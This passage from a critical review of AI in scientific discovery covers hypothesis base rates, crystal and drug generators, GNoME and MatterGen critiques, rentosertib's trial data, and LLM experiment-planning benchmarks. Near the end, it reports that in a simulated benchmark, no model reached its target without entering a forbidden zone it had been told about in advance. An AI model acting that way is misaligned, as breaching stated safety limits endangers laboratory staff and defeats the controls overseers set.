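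Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) fairly describes the hypotheses from both systems as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". A laboratory can test such a hypothesis in weeks, and an approved drug has already passed safety trials. An LLM's wide reading should also help most with hypotheses of this kind. None of these successes involved the harder kind, in which a scientist decides that an accepted theory is wrong. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern that the crystallography of the time ruled out. They expect that a model trained on that literature would have discarded the result.

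### How many positive results would be real?

Suppose an LLM produces 1,000 hypotheses and a laboratory tests them all. At conventional levels for a well-run study, the test detects 80% of the true hypotheses (its power) and wrongly supports 5% of the false ones (its false-positive rate). The share of positive results that are real then depends on the base rate, which is the share of the hypotheses that were true to begin with.

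| | 1% of hypotheses true | 10% of hypotheses true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 10 | 100 |
| True ones that test positive | 8 | 80 |
| False ones that test positive | 49.5 | 45 |
| Share of positives that are real | 14% | 64% |
| Share real after a second, independent positive test | 72% | 97% |

The last row assumes that another laboratory repeats every positive result with a test of the same quality, and that the two laboratories' errors are independent. If both use the same organoid and it causes the same errors, the second test adds much less evidence.

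Nobody has measured what share of LLM hypotheses are true. The share surely varies with the question and is probably lower for newer ideas. A drug that has already reduced scarring in rats has a fairly high chance of reducing it in a human organoid, but the rat result also means the hypothesis isn't very new. A hypothesis that nobody has any evidence for may be more exciting and will usually be false. A developer can raise the success rate by choosing safer ideas, so the rate means little unless we know how much evidence there was beforehand. LLMs can also generate as many hypotheses as the budget allows, and a growing backlog of untested ones gives laboratories a reason to test the safest first.

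This calculation also assumes one analysis per hypothesis. If a laboratory, or an agent that runs the study itself, tries five independent analyses and reports any that works, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. At a base rate of 10%, the share of positive results that are true then drops from 64% to between 28% and 33%, depending on how many more true hypotheses the extra analyses detect.

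### Looking convincing as evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply the same arithmetic to an earlier stage, at which somebody looks at an AI's output and finds it convincing. Let T mean that the output is right and C that it looks right. The strength of C as evidence is the likelihood ratio

Λ = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

and the share of convincing outputs that are right is Λρ / (Λρ + 1), where ρ is the odds of being right before anyone looked. The laboratory test above is a case of this, with Λ = 0.80/0.05 = 16. At a base rate of 1% the odds are 1 to 99, and the formula gives the 14% in the table.

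LLMs learn to write text that people find plausible, so their wrong outputs look convincing too. This raises the denominator of Λ. If wrong outputs look convincing as often as right ones, Λ is 1 and a convincing output is no more likely to be right than any other.

Kamitani and Shirakawa use "phantom evidence" to mean the evidence that an observer wrongly sees in such an output. The observer thinks the system picked one answer from an enormous number, N, when it really chose among a small number of typical outputs, k. In their illustration, N is a million, k is 50, and a right answer looks convincing 90% of the time. The observer then believes the output has multiplied the odds by 900,000, but the true factor is 45. That factor falls to about 2.7 if somebody tried 20 versions and showed the best one.

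These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, and the paper's detailed example is the reconstruction of images from brain scans. Hypotheses differ from such images in that few scientists would treat a well-written hypothesis as a finding. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that an output with no value as evidence can still be useful as a suggestion to test. The problem comes when suggestions are chosen for testing because they seem plausible, or when a paper cites a hypothesis's high place in a tournament as support for it.

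Their point about LLM judges applies to the tournaments. A judge that reads only the hypothesis cannot add information about whether it is true, however many rounds it runs. It can add information if it checks the hypothesis against data or papers that the generator did not use. They recommend measuring how often outputs look convincing when the target is absent. For hypothesis systems, a developer could do this by mixing in ideas that laboratories have refuted since the model's training data ended and counting how many finish near the top.

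## How many machine-designed molecules and materials have been made and shown to work?

Developers have published hit rates for some designed molecules, but such rates are missing for LLM hypotheses. The best data are for small proteins designed to bind to other proteins. Some hit rates are available for antibiotics, but almost none for crystals. One drug from a generative model has reached Phase 3, the large trials that usually come before a company applies for approval.

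### How a diffusion generator works

Most recent generators of crystals, and many for proteins, are diffusion models. During training, a program takes a known structure and adds random noise to it in many small steps. Handoko and Made, in *Artificial Intelligence and Generative Models for Materials Discovery*, give one step as

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · ε

Here x_0 is the original structure, written as a list of numbers, and x_t is the list after t steps. ε is fresh random noise from a bell curve with a spread of 1, and β_t is a small number that sets how much noise is added at step t. The two square roots keep the spread of the numbers the same, so the original fades as noise replaces it. If β is 0.02 at every step, about 13% of each original value remains after 200 steps and almost nothing after 500.

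A neural network then learns to remove the noise. It takes a noisy structure and the step number and estimates the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To generate a new structure, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise, usually adding a small amount of fresh noise each time, until a clean structure remains. Each run starts from different noise, so it normally produces a different structure.

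*MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023), a preprint later published in *Nature*, adapts diffusion models to crystals. It represents a crystal by its unit cell, the small box of atoms that repeats to fill the solid. An atom that noise pushes out through one face of the box comes back in through the opposite face, and the shape of the box drifts towards a cube of average density. Noise can't turn one element into another by small steps, so the program gradually replaces the elements with blanks and the network learns to fill them in.

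To steer the model towards a property, the team adds small modules to the trained network and trains it further on structures labelled with that property. It had 605,000 labelled structures for magnetic density but only 5,000 for bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a solid resists compression. During generation, the program runs the network twice at each step, once with the desired value and once without, and combines the two estimates of the noise:

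ε_used = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

In classifier-free guidance, the request has no effect at w = 0, and values above 1 exaggerate its effect, usually making the results less varied. With a limited number of calculations, the steered model found up to 47 new, stable structures above a high threshold for magnetic density, though none of them has been made. The labelled data contained 26 structures above that threshold.

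### Validity, uniqueness and novelty

Developers of molecule generators usually report scores for validity, uniqueness and novelty before anyone makes the molecules. Many of these generators write molecules as strings of characters called SMILES. For example, CC(CCC(=O)N)CN is 5-amino-4-methylpentanamide. Validity is the share of outputs that software can read as a chemically possible molecule. A string that lacks its last closing bracket, or gives a carbon atom five bonds, is invalid. Uniqueness is the share of valid outputs left after removing repeats, and novelty is the share of these distinct molecules that do not appear in the training data. If a model writes 1,000 strings, of which 950 are valid, 900 of those are distinct and 810 of those are new, it scores 95%, 95% and 90%.

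A chemist can learn very little from these figures. In 2019 Philipp Renz and colleagues built a deliberately trivial generator that inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule, and it scored almost perfectly on all three. The scores also depend on how many samples the model generates: MatterGen's uniqueness fell from 100% over 1,000 crystals to 86% over a million.

For crystals, developers add a fourth test, stability, which they calculate with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. DFT gives a compound's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements, but Riebesell et al. (2025) point out that this does not directly indicate stability. A compound with a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom looks very stable compared with the pure elements. But if a mixture of two other compounds with the same atoms reaches −1.1, the compound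 can lower its energy by turning into that mixture. It then lies 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the convex hull, the line of lowest energies.

Most of MatterGen's structures pass at that lenient threshold of 0.1, but only 13% of the 1,024 that the team calculated lay below the hull of the Materials Project, a widely used database. When the team added the compounds in two other databases, the figure dropped to 3%, or about 30 structures. A crystal can lose its "stable" label when new compounds are catalogued, because its stability is judged relative to known compounds.

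Developers may call a material validated before anyone has made it. The abstract of *DiffCrysGen* (2025), which describes a faster crystal generator, presents new magnetic materials that its developers "validate" with DFT calculations and say are potentially synthesizable. These calculations catch many bad structures but don't show whether anyone can make the good ones.

### From millions of designs to a few that work

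The losses between computer and laboratory are easiest to follow in an antibiotic project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, worked on two bacteria. For the one that causes gonorrhoea, they built new molecules around a fragment that a predictor had picked out as promising. For *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections, they let the models design without a starting fragment. MIT gave these approximate counts:

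| Stage | Gonorrhoea | *S. aureus* |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 7 million | 29 million |
| Left after computer filters | 1,000 | 90 |
| Chosen for synthesis | 80 | 90 |
| Made | 2 | 22 |
| Active against the bacterium in the laboratory | 1 | 6 |
| Lead compound that also worked in infected mice | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the 24 compounds that chemists made were active. This 29% hit rate is high for antibiotics, but it leaves out the designs lost at synthesis, the hardest step. Of about 170 designs that the team wanted, 4% became active compounds, mostly because nobody could readily make the others. Reporting only the 29% would be accurate but would mislead a manager planning a synthesis budget.

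An older method did about as well per compound tested. Several members of the same group had earlier trained a network to predict which existing molecules kill bacteria, and ran it over a catalogue of more than 107 million molecules. Jonathan Stokes and colleagues reported in 2020 that eight of the 23 they tested were active, or 35%. The bacteria and criteria differed and the numbers are small, so the two rates are not really distinguishable. The generator can also propose molecules outside the catalogue, which may matter a good deal when bacteria already resist the familiar classes of drug. Handoko and Made write that Stokes and colleagues used a network to "generate novel antibiotics", although their figure caption correctly describes prediction.

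Proteins largely avoid the synthesis problem because bacteria can make most small proteins from synthetic DNA. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson, Juergens and colleagues used a diffusion model to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. They tested 95 designs against each of five targets, including an influenza protein and the insulin receptor, and 19% bound. The laboratory's older method, based on physical energy calculations, had succeeded about a hundredth as often on the same targets.

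That is the clearest improvement over a baseline in this area, but the generator accounts for only part of it. The team also used AlphaFold 2 to discard designs that it did not predict would fold and bind as intended. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that this kind of filtering raised the success rate of designs from the old method nearly tenfold, so the generator and the filter may each account for about a factor of ten. The threshold for success was also generous, because the team counted binding at a concentration of 10 micromolar, and useful antibody drugs typically bind at a thousandth of that or less.

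Newer methods have even higher success rates. BindCraft designs binders by running AlphaFold 2 in reverse, and a 2025 paper in *Nature* reported that between 10% and 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target. With a range that wide, a hit rate reflects the target as much as the method. Binding is also an early stage in developing a drug. A protein can attach firmly to a receptor without changing what the receptor does, and a protein that does block the receptor may still break down in the blood or provoke the immune system.

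### GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals

GNoME is a predictor rather than a generative model, but its figures for new crystals are the largest in the field. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), by two of its developers at Google DeepMind, reports 2.2 million new crystals. All of them were calculated to be stable relative to previously known materials, but only 380,000 remained stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another.

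In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), two experienced solid-state chemists checked part of the list by hand. One entry, TbSmF₃₀, has 30 fluorine atoms for one terbium atom and one samarium atom. At their usual charges, the two metals would combine with only six fluorine atoms. The predicted crystal contains the rest as F₂ molecules, some of them loose, which no known fluoride contains. The chemists also counted 18,138 entries with promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 with technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these are about 11% of the 384,870 entries.

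Their most serious objection concerns disorder. When two metals have the same charge and nearly the same size, as terbium and samarium do, they normally mix at random over the available positions in a crystal. DFT calculations in a small cell give each metal its own positions, so the result looks like a new compound with lower symmetry. At 1,000 °C, a typical temperature for making these solids, random mixing can lower the free energy by up to 0.08 electronvolts per mixed position. The calculations are for absolute zero, so they leave this effect out. The chemists found signs of this problem across the whole database. Its four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry and cover about 34% of the entries. Among crystals made in the laboratory, only one such type is in the top 24, and it covers about 1%.

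Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known counterpart for the structure of every one. That sample is too small to rule out tens of thousands of exceptions. If a quarter of the database had truly new structures, a draw of ten would miss them all about 6% of the time. A compound with a known structure can also be new, since chemists often discover new compositions in known arrangements. Cheetham and Seshadri accept this. They found the overall compositions credible and expected some entries to be strikingly new, though they had not yet found one.

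A separate complaint concerns duplicate structures. *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases* (Anosova, 2025) reports entries that match in the coordinates of every atom, in collections that include GNoME's. Independent simulations should almost never produce such matches. Late in 2025, *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* reported that critics were calling for the retraction of the *Nature* paper.

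The developers' strongest evidence for GNoME is still the 736 structures that other laboratories made independently. These are real compounds and support the method, but they don't give a success rate, because those laboratories weren't working through GNoME's list and nobody knows how many of its other entries they had tried and failed to make. Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies* notes that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory set its robotic A-Lab to work on closing the gap between predicted and synthesized materials. A better test would be for several groups to try to make 100 randomly drawn entries, leaving out the radioactive ones.

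### Was MatterGen's compound new?

Only one compound designed by MatterGen has been synthesised. The model proposed TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, when its developers asked for a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals. In the synthesised sample, the two metals were mixed at random, and the measured bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals. Microsoft calls the material novel on its *MatterGen* page.

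In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) disputes that MatterGen's tantalum-chromium oxide was new. Chemists first reported a tantalum-chromium oxide with the same disordered structure in 1971, and its structure was published in 1972. That oxide contains equal amounts of the two metals, while MatterGen's design has two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom. The 1972 structure is in the reference set that MatterGen's developers used to check novelty, and the training data contain three versions of the compound in which the metals are artificially ordered. The check did not match these to MatterGen's design, apparently because it compared one ordered arrangement with another.

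Juelsholt also reanalysed the team's X-ray data. The original analysis had set the thermal motion of the atoms to zero, which is physically impossible. With realistic motion, the analysis gives a metal content of 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, which is closer to the old compound than to the design, and about 10% of a chromium oxide impurity instead of 2%. Juelsholt admits that the best fit needed a correction for an instrument whose details the team had not published. The new composition could therefore also be wrong, but measuring the sample again would settle the question.

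Juelsholt seems right about novelty. Chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium mix in this structure over a wide range of proportions, so another proportion within that range is a small step, even if nobody had made that exact one. The known compound also has a higher bulk modulus, at 181 gigapascals. Juelsholt also argues that a model that understood the property should have proposed the older compound. This argument is less convincing, because the developers steered the model to produce plausible structures near a target and did not claim it would find the best composition in each family. Juelsholt also treats the bulk modulus as a measure of hardness, though Zeni and colleagues had pointed out that a superhard material needs other properties too, such as resistance to shear.

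Juelsholt could not match any of MatterGen's other public designs to a known compound, except some iron-based oxides that the developers had already flagged as probably disordered. This is mildly encouraging, but neither paper reports making any of the unmatched designs. So far, one compound has been made, with a property fairly close to the one requested, and no material is clearly new. Handoko and Made cite the same compound as experimentally validated, without mentioning the disorder.

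### Rentosertib in patients

Medicines have gone much further than crystals. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and patients gradually lose the ability to breathe. It blocks TNIK, an enzyme that helps drive scarring. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company chose the target with predictive AI and then generated the molecule with AI. The later trial paper, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, says the target was also found with generative AI. Researchers had long studied TNIK, as the drug's developers acknowledge in *AI Meets IPF*, so only its link to IPF was new.

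*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how Insilico designed the drug. The company started from the structure of the enzyme's hinge, a strip that connects its two halves. The model generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with a particular amino acid there, and the design also included a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket nearby. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to nominating the drug for preclinical development. A first trial in 78 healthy volunteers raised no serious safety concerns.

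The Phase 2a trial, in China, randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual treatment. Neither patients nor doctors knew who received what. Its main purpose was to test safety, and side effects occurred at similar rates in all four groups. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It normally falls in IPF, often by around 200 millilitres a year without treatment. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives the results for the highest dose and the placebo:

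| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml. If the groups are independent and their averages are normally distributed, the confidence intervals imply that the true difference is probably between −10 and 250 ml. The drug may well work, but with so few patients the data do not quite rule out that it has no effect. The trial also compared three doses with the placebo, and the best of three results tends to overstate that dose's effect. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive, although patients at the highest dose reported less trouble from coughing.

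Reviews have already dropped some of this caution. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* gives the 98.4 ml as a statistically significant improvement "versus placebo", but that figure is the change within the treated group. The confidence interval for that change excludes zero, while the interval for the difference from placebo appears to include it. The review does warn that the 18 months and the reported cost of about $150,000 are the industry's own figures.

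Insilico announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026, and called it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well. A larger and longer trial can settle whether the gain in lung capacity is real, but not whether AI was necessary, since no conventional team was given the same disease and budget.

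### Why better models have not yet meant better medicines

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) covers drugs discovered with all kinds of AI, not only generative models. It reports that 80% to 90% passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with a considerably lower historical average. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug helps patients, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate, though the sample was small. This pattern is what one would expect if AI were good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but no better than other methods at choosing what those molecules should act on.

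Andreas Bender of Khalifa University and colleagues published the perspective *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. According to KUST Review, the university's magazine, they argue that developers should consider from the start how doctors will use a model's output, and that the data must be able to predict what developers want to know. A benchmark can score a model on predicting how tightly a molecule binds to an enzyme in a test tube. If blocking the enzyme does nothing for the disease, more accurate predictions only help find molecules that bind more tightly and still fail later.

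Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, warn that data on drugs differ in amount and kind from the data behind AI's successes in other fields, and that they lose their meaning without the hypothesis and method that produced them. Whether a compound is toxic, unlike whether a photograph shows a cat, depends on the dose, the tissue, the length of treatment and the patient. A database that records only "toxic" or "not toxic" omits most of this information, and a larger model trained on the same labels cannot recover it.

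The economics also favour picking the right target over designing molecules faster. In an essay for the OECD, Szalay uses cost figures from Bender and Cortés-Ciriano to argue that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve the total cost of a project. Simple arithmetic makes the claim plausible. If 50% of drugs pass Phase 1, 30% pass Phase 2 and 60% pass Phase 3, then 9% get through all three. Cutting each failure rate by a fifth raises the pass rates to 60%, 44% and 68%, so 18% get through and a company needs half as many candidates for each drug that reaches patients. Szalay adds that saving on experiments matters more than avoiding failures in the earliest phases, where generators have their best results.

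Speed is also useful. If a conventional team needed four years to reach the point that Insilico reached in 18 months, patients would get a successful drug two and a half years sooner. If the drug failed, the company would find out sooner and could spend its money elsewhere. But the trials take as long as before, because fibrosis still progresses at the same rate.

Bender and colleagues are arguably judging a young technology by results that take years to arrive. Drugs designed with the models of 2026 will not have Phase 3 results until the 2030s, so the lack of a proven benefit now is weak evidence that there will be none. But it does count against claims that AI has already transformed drug development. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) make the same complaint about the industry's rhetoric in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. One of Bender's co-authors, writing in the Timmerman Report,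 is more hopeful and thinks researchers are learning which tasks AI does well and under what conditions. Companies could speed this up by publishing their failed candidates along with the successful ones, including how they chose each target and how many compounds they had to make.

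## Can models design, run and interpret experiments?

Surveys usually put laboratory work under one heading, such as "experiment planning and execution", although it involves three different jobs: choosing the next experiment, turning that choice into instructions a person or robot can follow, and interpreting the result. Software without an LLM already does some of this well, so it is the natural baseline.

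### Choosing the next experiment

A chemist who wants a better yield can change the temperature, solvent or catalyst, but every attempt uses material and time. Bayesian optimisation is the standard way to automate the choice of what to try next. A statistical model predicts the result of each untried experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. A rule picks the experiment with the largest potential gain, and the model updates its predictions after each result. This process is a closed loop if machines run the experiments and return the measurements.

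Suppose a reaction gave a 70% yield at 80 °C, and the next attempt can be at 90, 100 or 120 °C. Before any experiment, the model assumed a yield of 50% at every temperature, give or take 20 points. It also assumes that results at nearby temperatures are correlated, and that the correlation ρ falls with the distance d in degrees:

ρ = exp(−d²/800)

After one result, the predicted yield at another temperature is μ = 50 + ρ × (70 − 50), and its uncertainty is σ = 20 × √(1 − ρ²). A common rule then picks the experiment with the largest expected improvement over the best yield so far:

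EI = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (points) | Expected improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 67.6% | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 °C | 62.1% | 15.9 | 3.2 |
| 120 °C | 52.7% | 19.8 | 2.1 |

The rule picks 100 °C because, although the predicted yield is lower there than at 90 °C, the prediction is more uncertain, which makes the expected improvement larger. If the experiment gives 76%, the model has measurements on both sides of 90 °C and now predicts 75.3% there with an uncertainty of only 3.5 points, so the expected improvement at 90 °C falls to 1.1. At 120 °C it is 1.8, so that becomes the next experiment.

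Robots were designing, running and interpreting experiments in a loop before anyone connected them to LLMs. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, a review of work published up to early September 2026, describe a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments on light-driven catalysts in eight days in 2020 and found mixtures six times more active than the initial ones. Kumar and colleagues argue that an LLM should have to beat this kind of machine, and that beating random search proves little.

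An LLM can still contribute chemists' knowledge, for example that a product tends to break down above 110 °C, which the flat starting guess of 50% ignores. Kumar and colleagues describe a method by Mottafegh and Ahn in which an LLM turns such remarks into a better starting guess, which the optimiser discounts if the measurements contradict it. In another method, BO-ICL, the LLM replaces the statistical model and predicts new results from the past experiments in its prompt. In live tests on catalysts that make carbon monoxide, BO-ICL came close to the highest yield that thermodynamics allows within 6 rounds for a pool of 3,700 candidates and within 10 for a pool of 360,000.

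GOLLuM, published in August 2026, probably has the best comparison with conventional methods. It trains an LLM's internal representation of experiments on their outcomes. Its developers report that, over 23 tasks in chemistry, materials and related fields, it matched traditional Bayesian optimisation with over 40% fewer experiments. In all three methods, the LLM supplies knowledge or predictions, and an explicit rule still weighs possible gain against uncertainty.

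LLMs have done worse when they choose the experiments themselves. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) gave three low-cost LLM agents a simulated greenhouse with four compartments, where crops take months and a planting can't be undone. The preregistered study used 48 sites the agents had not seen. The agents performed about as well as a standard grower's setting and clearly worse than a Bayesian optimiser that started from that setting. They planted all compartments at once, in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. Stronger models might plan better.

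AI Scientists' Last Exam tested stronger models on real equipment. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that the test's developers connected seven models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore, where the models directed 4,079 real experiments. In most of the optimisation tasks, a model had 12 rounds to find a recipe, such as a mixture of four liquids with a given colour. Three of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, as did 15 runs on the matching task in Singapore. None of the 54 runs with eight liquids met it. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 in the laboratory.

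The developers also made the equipment dispense wrong amounts partway through some runs, without telling the models. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Claude retested an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed, but it went on mixing old and new data until the last round. Kimi noticed a similar inconsistency and attributed it to noise. A simple Bayesian optimiser would probably struggle here too, because it assumes that old measurements remain valid. DeepTech深科技 gives no optimiser score on these tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the models rather than the tight target and the 12-round limit.

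An LLM can do well with more experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that a loop in which GPT-5 designed the experiments cut production cost by 40%, though this took more than 36,000 recipes.

Choosing experiments is easier when tuning a recipe, because each one produces a number to maximise. A scientist who wants to know why something happens must choose between different kinds of experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records available at a decision point and had to commit to a next step. The researchers graded that step on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

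The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each passed about 41% of the criteria. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% for criteria about identifying what something is and 21% for criteria about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one task, a compound strongly activated a signalling pathway before the cells died, and nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the death. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. After the researchers added "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" to the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

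The researchers retried five failed core decisions with a hint of this kind, and GPT-6 Astra passed all five. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably use it. That seems right, but the hint also contains the judgement that the task was meant to test, so an agent that needs it still depends on an expert. The benchmark also has weaknesses. Each agent ran only once per task, the laboratory's own decision may not have been the best one, and Gamow Labs, the company behind the benchmark, offers to produce more such tasks for partners.

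Past records can't be used directly to grade an experiment that nobody ran. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) partly solves this problem for 52 tasks by having a second agent simulate the laboratory. This agent works out what the proposed experiment would have shown, using the laboratory's raw material and calculators built from its records. The paper reports that this almost eliminates readings that deviate from the real records. The results are presumably less reliable for designs very different from anything in the records.

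### From a plan to a physical experiment

Nearly every survey includes two LLM agents from the GPT-4 period, Coscientist and ChemCrow. Coscientist, a chemistry agent that surveys label very differently, was tested on six tasks, including improving a widely used reaction for joining carbon atoms. ChemCrow combined GPT-4 with 18 expert-designed chemistry tools. It planned and carried out syntheses of the insect repellent DEET and three catalysts, and it helped find a new dye-like molecule.

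*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) accepts that such agents can automate parts of the experimental cycle, but not that they can work as scientists without supervision. People had set the goals and chosen the tools, and a few demonstrations cannot reveal rare hazards. Even six attempts without an accident would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate of up to 39%.

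It is also hard to say which part of an agent deserves the credit. If an LLM calls a program that plans synthesis routes, the quality of the route depends mainly on that program. Kumar and colleagues note that tools do not help equally on every task. A specialist tool helps when it matches the question, and otherwise the underlying model sets the limit. They separate five levels of laboratory autonomy by what a system is allowed to do:

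| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L1, advisory | Suggests information or procedures | Choose and carry out every step |
| L2, computational | Also calls software, databases and code | Do all the physical work |
| L3, supervised | Sends procedures to laboratory equipment | Approve key steps or deal with exceptions |
| L4, closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments within a fixed safe range | Set the goal and the range |
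| L5, extended | Changes its plans, recovers from failures and pursues goals in several stages | Intervene rarely, and limit safety risks, resources and access |

The 2020 robot fits L4 without an LLM, so a system's level is weak evidence of what its language model can do. A system with a capable model may still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. In a simulated part of AI Scientists' Last Exam, the developers told the models in advance which results were off limits, but no model completed a run that reached the target without entering the forbidden zone. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 for optimisation in simulation and 24.98 for safety.

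Models are more dependable at translating written procedures into instructions for robots. Chemists write for other chemists, so they leave out details such as how fast to add a liquid, but a robot needs every step. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2026 system by Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin in which an LLM extracts a synthesis from a paper and rewrites it in XDL, a formal language for chemical procedures. A simulator checks the result against the available hardware before the robot starts. The system carried out six published syntheses on two robotic platforms. Another system, AutoLabs, turns plain instructions into files for liquid-handling robots. On difficult tasks, its procedures came close to those written by experts. Stronger reasoning models reduced its errors in quantities by more than 85%.

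These systems succeed partly because a program can reject an impossible instruction before anyone wastes material. They also save people time. In a user study, ORGANA, a robotic assistant that takes instructions in everyday language, saved people 80% of their time on average. Models still have difficulty reading the original papers, though. On RxnBench, which tests models on whole chemistry papers, none answered more than half of the questions correctly.

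### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes solid inorganic compounds, has provided one of the most public tests of automated reading of results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The targets came from databases of crystals that calculations predict to be stable, including data from Google DeepMind, the developer of GNoME.

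For each target, a language-processing model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes based on similar known materials. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at angles that depend on their spacing, so each compound gives a characteristic pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models identified the compounds in the pattern, and software checked the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target made up no more than half of the product, an algorithm suggested another recipe based on the reactions seen so far and their calculated energies.

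Two groups of chemists, at Princeton and University College London, went through the published X-ray patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 43 compounds, because the A-Lab team had made two more with human help. In seven of these, the target was less than half of the product. Among the other 36, they found at least one error in 35:

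| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| The claimed ordering of the atoms has no evidence, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Disorder was the biggest problem, as it was for MatterGen's compound and many of GNoME's. The predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, has magnesium and nickel in fixed positions, which should produce extra peaks in the diffraction pattern. The measured pattern lacks those peaks and matches a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Five other compounds contain lead and antimony and appear to be variants of Naples Yellow, a pigment known since ancient Egypt.

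Leeman and colleagues did not have the original data files for this analysis, so they reconstructed the measurements from published figures. They say their own fits are not definitive, but whether an expected peak is missing does not depend much on the fine details of the fit.

Gerbrand Ceder, the senior scientist on the A-Lab paper, first replied with new evidence that the samples contained the right elements. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also conceded a person can do a better refinement and said the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

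*Nature* later published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, with reviewers checking the work, and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes but found four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The 36 confirmed successes are a different set from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.

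The paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and reports a success rate of 63%, down from 71%. A synthesis now counts as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. This removes much of the conflict with the critics, since the disordered versions are often the known compounds. The correction therefore drops the paper's most important claim, that the lab discovered new materials. The copy in PubMed Central still has a summary line reporting 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

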